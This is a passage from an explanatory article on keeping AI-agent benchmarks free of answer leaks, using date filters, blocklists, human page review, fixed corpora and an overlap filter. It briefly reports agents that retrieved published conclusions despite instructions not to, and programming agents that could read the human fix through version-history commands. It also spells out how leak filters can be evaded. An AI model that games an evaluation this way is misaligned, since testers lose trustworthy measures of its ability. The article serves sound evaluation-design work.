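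Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. That limit applies to the claims with some earlier evidence, which account for only about 1.4 of the 6.3 points. For the other claims, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from hindsight and how much from having any evidence at all.

On QuanTemp++, the same comparison showed almost no difference. About 91% of the evidence the model read there passed the date check, which suggests that the "before:" operator worked far better than in the forecasting audit. But the check could miss the kind of leak that El Lahib and colleagues found, because Lu and Setiawan took most of the dates from web addresses and search snippets, and both may keep the old date after a page is updated.

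#### What the model remembers

To test whether Qwen3-14B relied on memory, Lu and Setiawan removed all the evidence and replaced names, places and dates in the AVeriTeC claims with placeholders. The model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, because two changes nearly cancelled out. The share of true claims it recognised dropped from 42.1% to 13.1%, while the share of false claims it rejected rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. Lu and Setiawan conclude that the model had recognised many true claims by recalling how events turned out.

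Removing names can also make a claim impossible to judge. In one case, the program mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the model had to decide whether an unnamed country had developed a vaccine against an unnamed person. As a control, the researchers ran GPT-2-XL, whose training text ended in 2017, before nearly all the claims were made. It accepted more true claims after the names were removed, which supports their explanation. But on the original claims, GPT-2-XL did worse than a program that always answers "false", so it is a poor guide to how much a capable model loses without names.

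*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating how much a model's memory improves its forecasts by comparing its errors on questions resolved before and after its training ended, adjusting for question difficulty. Testers could then correct the score for what the model already knew.

### Checking the text, and what it costs

Filters based on a page's date or address can miss leaked information in its text. Zhang and colleagues built a system, TimeSPEC, that checks the text of the forecast. It searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast, then removes every claim that became public after the cutoff. If it finds any, it searches again, and the final forecast can use only claims that passed the check. On the 827 recent questions, this cut the leakage rate from 16.7–18.5% to 2.7–4.2%.

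The true reduction in leakage may be smaller than reported, because the researchers measured leakage with almost the same procedure that TimeSPEC uses to remove it. Both use Perplexity to settle uncertain dates, so a false date that gets past the filter will probably get past the measurement too.

On 1,942 older questions, the check lowered accuracy, defined as 1 minus the Brier score, by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The drop was larger where later knowledge was most valuable. When Qwen3.5-35B ranked stocks as of December 2019, just before the pandemic, its score fell from 0.724 to 0.613, while on US Supreme Court cases it fell only from 0.835 to 0.818. Zhang and colleagues regard such a drop as a correction, since the model never had the skill that the higher score implied. That is plausible for the stocks, but a strict filter can also remove legitimate evidence, and the drop alone isn't enough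 to distinguish these explanations.

Paleka and colleagues warn that filtering by content could also lead testers to overestimate an agent's ability. Suppose an article from 2023 predicted that a bill would fail, and its editors updated it after the bill passed. A forecaster in 2023 would have read the original and might have been misled. The filter correctly removes the updated article, but the original is gone too, so the agent can't be misled by it.

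Testers also have to decide whether to accept pages they can't date. These pages may contain later information, but rejecting them left no pages to read for more than half of the AVeriTeC claims.

*FutureSim* (2026) avoids live search. Its agents can read only a frozen collection of 7.36 million news articles, and only those published up to the simulation's current date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that agents can't find relevant material the collectors left out. Its own 287-question test combines an archive with the live web and limits both to earlier pages. This gives agents more to find, but the test again depends on dating the live pages correctly.

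## Building the limit into the search tool or the document collection

A search tool can apply several limits at once, so a page that gets past one may still be blocked by another. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) combined six limits in a test of biomedical research, and its agents never had to decide whether to open the source paper. Other researchers have had a person approve each page, or have replaced the web with a fixed corpus. None of these methods relies on the agent to follow instructions, but each can also exclude pages that the agent has good reason to read.

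### Six limits in BioStudyBench

BioStudyBench tests whether an agent can match the findings of a published study by analysing public data. Each of its 25 tasks comes from one paper. The agent gets the name of a public dataset and a neutral question, such as how common night work is among employed people in Brazil. It has to download the data, analyse them and report an estimate. It passes if its main estimate falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the agent has to match the association's direction and statistical significance.

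An agent that found the paper could copy the result. All 25 papers first appeared between July and September 2026, after the stated knowledge cutoffs of the eight models tested, so a leak was more likely to come from search than from training. Li and colleagues had reason not to rely on the prompt to prevent this. They cite Jung and colleagues (2026), who reported in *Can AI agents synthesize scientific conclusions?* that agents retrieved the published conclusion "even when instructed not to".

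The researchers restricted literature search rather than removing it, because an agent needs earlier papers to learn how a survey defines its variables.

Their tools put the cutoff date into every query they send to PubMed and the other databases, then check the date of every record that comes back. They recheck because databases sometimes enter January 1 when only the year is available. A paper from September 2026 may then be dated January 1, 2026, and pass a June 2026 cutoff. A recheck that reads the same placeholder would also pass the paper, so the tool has to reject such dates or look up the actual dates elsewhere.

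The tools also remove links from a record to later papers that cite it, because an agent reading an older study could otherwise follow one to the paper it is supposed to match. Even that paper's title can give away the result. For example, one source paper about cardiovascular health in Peru has "a Reverse Socioeconomic Gradient" in its title.

Each task has its own blocklist with the source paper's DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), its PubMed and PubMed Central IDs, and its URLs on the publisher's site. The blocklist catches the paper even if its date is wrong. The precedent is PaperBench (2025), a benchmark by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues that tests whether agents can replicate AI research. According to Li and colleagues, PaperBench had a list of prohibited code repositories for each paper but no date limit on web access.

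The researchers switch off general web search. The agent can still run commands, but these can reach only allowlisted data and software hosts, such as the servers where US health agencies publish survey files and drug safety reports. Each run has its own isolated workspace, and the researchers store the paper's findings outside it, where the agent's code can't read them.

### What a count of zero proves

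The tools returned 8,071 records across 17,429 calls, and none had a date after the cutoff. This shows that the filter worked as designed, but it is weaker evidence that nothing leaked. The tools filtered records by these same dates, so the count of late records would be zero even if many of the dates were wrong. A correctly dated record may also contain text added later, as the forecasting audits found.

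The count covers the records the tools returned, but agents could also download files from the permitted hosts. A government statistics server may hold reports as well as data, and a report could contain the figure the agent is meant to calculate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their date filters and host restrictions can't guarantee that every accessible source is free of answers.

It is also unclear which runs the count includes. Eight models each doing 25 tasks three times makes 600 runs. At the reported averages, those runs took about 45,000 turns, well over twice the number of tool calls.

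After each run, an audit looks up every identifier the agent encountered, including any it cited from memory, in the Europe PMC and Crossref databases. It flags papers that first appeared after the cutoff. This could catch a late paper that another database had misdated, but Li and colleagues don't report how many papers it flagged. They also didn't test the agent with the filter off, so their results don't show how much a leak would have raised the scores.

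A search filter can't stop a model from passing a task without searching. The models also attempted every task without data or tools, and each passed between 24% and 51% of them. With data and tools, the pass rates were 56% to 95%, an average gain of 47 points. If an agent had found a source paper despite the filter, its success would be part of that gain.

Models can pass without data because many findings are easy to guess. In a separate test, GPT-6 Sol saw only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its knowledge cutoff. It said it didn't know 85% of the findings, yet it matched the direction and significance of 83% of those that were not null results. The researchers used these guesses to screen out predictable papers when they chose the 25 tasks, but the models still passed some of them without data. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent analysed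 the data or that it found the paper.

### Voiding a success after the run

Some agents have tools that a tester can't fully switch off. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, faced this problem with programming benchmarks built from real software projects. The agent has to fix a reported fault, but the project's version history may contain the fix that human programmers wrote.

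The team banned web retrieval, although some fault reports link to pages or images that an agent might need. It also banned "git log" and "git show", two commands that display a project's past changes. The team disabled these commands in agents whose settings allowed it. For the other agents, it used a program to search the trajectory after each run, and counted any successful run that contained either command as a failure.

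This removes any gain from breaking the rule, even though the tool doesn't enforce it. But searching for two command names misses other commands that can show old versions of a file. It can also void the success of an agent that ran "git log" out of habit and learned nothing useful. The CodeArts Model Team doesn't report how many successes it voided, so we can't tell whether the rule changed the scores.

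### A person who checks every page

A person can recognise a leak that a blocklist of addresses and commands would miss. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used human reviewers to test a mathematics agent on First Proof, two sets of ten research problems from expert mathematicians. The solutions are public, and other teams have posted their own attempts.

When the agent tried to open a web page, a reviewer checked its address and content against the problem. The reviewer rejected any page that contained, summarised or pointed directly to a known solution, including forum posts and articles that revealed the proof strategy. Only approved pages reached the rest of the system. Zhao and colleagues reviewed each page because an otherwise acceptable website may have one that discusses the problem. They report that no page containing or revealing a reference solution got through.

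The agent produced eight correct solutions out of ten on each set, according to expert graders. We don't know how much the review contributed because the paper doesn't say how many pages the reviewers saw or rejected. The team recorded the addresses, so someone could check this later.

The reviewers also had to make difficult judgments, because a theorem from a related paper may be the kind of help a mathematician would look for, or it may give away the main idea of the proof. Another reviewer might judge the same theorem differently. Search snippets could also reveal part of a solution before any review.

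This method is practical for twenty problems, but reviewing the 8,071 records that BioStudyBench's tools returned would take more than 130 hours at one minute each. Zhao and colleagues used less laborious controls for their larger tests. They switched off the web for 300 formalised conjectures and used an automatic filter for 30 problems taken from published papers.

### Replacing the web with a fixed corpus

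With a fixed corpus, the checking happens once, before any agent runs. BrowseComp has no list of the pages that support its answers, so Chen and colleagues had to find them before building BrowseComp-Plus. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for pages supporting every clue. The model failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because at least one of the pages failed to download.

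Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours reviewing the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passages that supported each clue and checked whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

A corpus of only useful pages would make the search too easy, so the researchers added distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the researchers collected up to 100 Google results for each query. In the finished corpus, each question has an average of 6.1 pages of evidence, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and about 76 distractors.

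#### What the corpus makes comparable

On the live web, two agents may get different results because they use different search engines or because the web changed between the tests. With a fixed corpus, a tester can change one part of the system and keep everything else the same. The table compares a keyword retriever with one that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

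| Model | No search | Keyword retriever (BM25) | Embedding retriever (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |

The better retriever added about 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled the scores of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so its main difficulty was finding the pages. A corpus can't control what a model saw in training, which may have affected the first column. The researchers suspect that o3 and GPT-5 may have already seen BrowseComp.

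Testers can also use the corpus to compare ways of searching. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compared an agent that queries a search index with one that searches the files directly through command-line tools.

A fixed corpus can still contain a leak, such as a page that discusses a test question. But a tester can scan 100,195 documents for the wording of the questions, delete any copies, and be sure no new ones will appear.

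#### What it gives up in realism

The corpus contains only text, so it doesn't test whether an agent can use interactive pages, read tables in a PDF or understand a video. The choice of questions may also favour some agents. About a third of the original questions are missing, largely because o3 or the annotators couldn't find and download enough evidence, and the missing questions may well have been the harder ones. Chen and colleagues warn that using o3 to find the evidence may have favoured pages that it finds easily.

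GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live search, between its scores with the two retrievers. Whether the corpus is easier or harder than the web therefore depends on the retriever, though leaks may have raised the live score.

Size is another concern, since a real search engine covers billions of pages. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added a large collection of educational web pages, which made the corpus about 98 times larger (they say about ten times), at 9,771,311 documents. They conclude that the larger corpus doesn't change how the retrievers and agents compare.

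The embedding retriever stayed ahead of BM25 in the larger corpus, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 with Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 with Search-R1. With BM25, Search-R1 went from 0.4 points ahead of Qwen3-32B in the original corpus to 0.7 points behind in the larger one, though differences this small could be chance. Both agents are also poorly suited to the test, because they scored about 10% at best and made fewer than two searches per question. GPT-5 made more than 20, but nobody has shown how it would do in the larger corpus.

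*CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions with a much larger collection of about 553 million web documents, which other researchers had built independently of the benchmark. The collection was therefore not tailored to the questions, but its size makes it harder to screen for leaks.

Another test in *CORE* runs 232 BrowseComp questions answerable from Wikipedia against a November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, which has about six million articles. BrowseComp appeared in 2025, so this corpus can't contain copies of its answer key.

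### Leaking the source on purpose

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of lifting the limits on a fixed corpus. They asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, one of their recent projects. An agent gets the research question as it stood before the project's main findings and has to find those papers.

In the main test, the agent can search 190,896 papers by title and abstract, but only those published before the project's own paper. That paper is the source, and its reference list gives away much of the answer, so the researchers withhold both and turn off web access.

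An agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash received extra help on a smaller set of 203 questions. The score is the share of the right papers among the agent's top 20. Core questions concern the whole project, and subfield questions concern one line of research within it.

| What the agent had | Core questions | Subfield questions |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus only | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| The corpus and web search | 0.38 | 0.47 |
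| The corpus and the source's title and abstract | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| The corpus and the source's reference list | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The reference list nearly doubled the score on core questions. It helped much less on subfield questions, probably because the source papers cite 95% of the right answers to core questions but only 56% of the right answers to subfield questions.

Web search made no difference, even though the source paper appeared in the search results for 85 of the 203 questions. If each appearance had helped as much as having the reference list, and core questions had been affected as often as the rest, the core score would have risen by about 0.15.

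A likely explanation is that the page-reading tool cut each page to its first 6,000 characters and allowed at most five pages per question. A paper's reference list comes at the end, so an agent that opened the source would rarely have seen the list. The test therefore doesn't show that web search is harmless. An agent whose tool returns whole documents, as Anthropic's does, could read the list. With only 46 core questions, the test could also have missed a small effect.

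The reference list gives a useful estimate of the harm that this one source could do. Kim and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on what any leak could achieve, which is too strong, because the list doesn't show which papers the authors chose, and a copy of the benchmark's own answers would help an agent more. Without the last row of the table, a tester might have concluded from the web result that an agent could gain little from the source.

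### A filter for one source article

The automatic filter that Zhao and colleagues used is a good model for testers who want agents to keep searching the live web. It discarded any search result or page that led to the source paper, including other versions of the paper, the publisher's page and copies on sites such as ResearchGate. It also discarded results whose text quoted the problem.

A similar filter for the invented article about the Cape Orrin lighthouse could look like this.

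| Part | What the tester enters | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The article's address and page number, with its mobile, print and older versions | Removes the result or refuses the page |
| Known copies | Mirrors, translations and archived versions found before the test | Removes the result or refuses the page |
| Title | "Cape Orrin lighthouse" | Marks the page for manual review |
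| Text overlap | The full text of the article and a limit of 10% | Removes or refuses any page above the limit |
| Log | Nothing | Records the query or address, the rule that applied and the overlap |

A matching title alone shouldn't be enough to block a page. Survey papers usually have long, distinctive titles, but an answer article called "Cape Orrin lighthouse" may share its title with a page from the lighthouse's museum, which the agent should be able to use.

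To measure overlap, the filter splits both texts into all their sequences of eight consecutive words:

Overlap = |*E*(*s*) ∩ *E*(*d*)| / |*E*(*s*)|

Here *E*(*s*) is the set of sequences in the source article and *E*(*d*) is the set in the page. A 1,000-word article with no repeated sequences has 993 of them.

Suppose a travel site has copied 600 consecutive words of the article into a page headlined "Ten towers worth the trip". No identifier or title matches, but the page shares 593 sequences with the article, an overlap of 60%, so the filter blocks it. The agent can still read an obituary of the engineer that quotes one 30-word sentence from the article, because the obituary shares only 23 sequences, or 2.3%.

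The filter would miss a history blog whose author had read the article and retold it: "When flames gutted the old tower in 1871, Ada Merrin gave the cape a new one of cast iron." This sentence gives the whole answer but shares no sequence with the article. The tester could block every page that contains both "Merrin" and "cast iron", but that would also remove the foundry accounts that the agent is supposed to find. If the blogger had worked from those accounts instead, the same sentence would be legitimate evidence.

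A 40-word snippet contains at most 33 of the 993 sequences, so it can never reach the 10% limit. The harness therefore has to download and check the full page before showing the agent the snippet, which makes every search slower.

The tester can use the log of refusals to count how often the agent came across the source, and can read a sample to see how many refusals blocked useful pages. The agent should get the same message as for a broken link, because it would learn what to look for elsewhere from a message such as "this page contains the answer".

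### Where a tester can install the filter

The full filter works only if the tester's own software handles the results before the model sees them. The search service then needs no blocking option, as in the STORM tests.

Other services run the search on their own servers and pass the pages straight to the model, so a tester can't compare a page's text with the source before the model reads it. Anthropic's tools and Perplexity's API do accept blocklists, so the tester can block the addresses of the source and its known copies.

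The web versions of deep research products gave testers even less control. Wiki Live Challenge tested six of them, and the researchers could change only the prompt. One of the six was Perplexity's, so finding no leakage through that company's filtered API wouldn't show that its web product avoids the source.

### What the limits cost

Every limit can remove legitimate evidence. In one BioStudyBench run, GPT-6 Luna got no usable table from a US database of deaths and declined to give an estimate. An agent with the open web might have found the numbers elsewhere, although Li and colleagues note that models often don't look for another route when a data source fails. Blocking one paper and its copies removes very little evidence, but much more is lost if the tool blocks Hugging Face or the whole web. Even a broad limit may be harmless if the document collection suits the task, as in ScholarCatalyst,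 where the agent did just as well without the web.

Blocklists need continual upkeep because new copies keep appearing, as the growth of Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam shows. A fixed corpus doesn't need new entries, but it takes work to build and its contents become outdated. BioStudyBench's tasks are protected only until models have training data from after September 2026. Li and colleagues can make new tasks with their largely automated process, but it had to start with 404,019 PubMed records to produce 25 tasks.

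A more basic objection is that these tests are unrealistic, because someone who asks an agent about night work in Brazil wants it to find the study that answers the question. But BioStudyBench is meant to test whether an agent can do the analysis when no such study exists yet, so the date limit makes the test more realistic for that purpose. The objection is stronger for fixed corpora. Kim and colleagues describe their own corpus as an easier version of the real problem, because arXiv alone has more than three million papers.

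Testers can address this by reporting a live-web score alongside the restricted one, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-5. That works only for models that testers can connect to their own search tools. A company's finished research product has its own search system, so a fixed corpus can test the model inside it but not the product itself.
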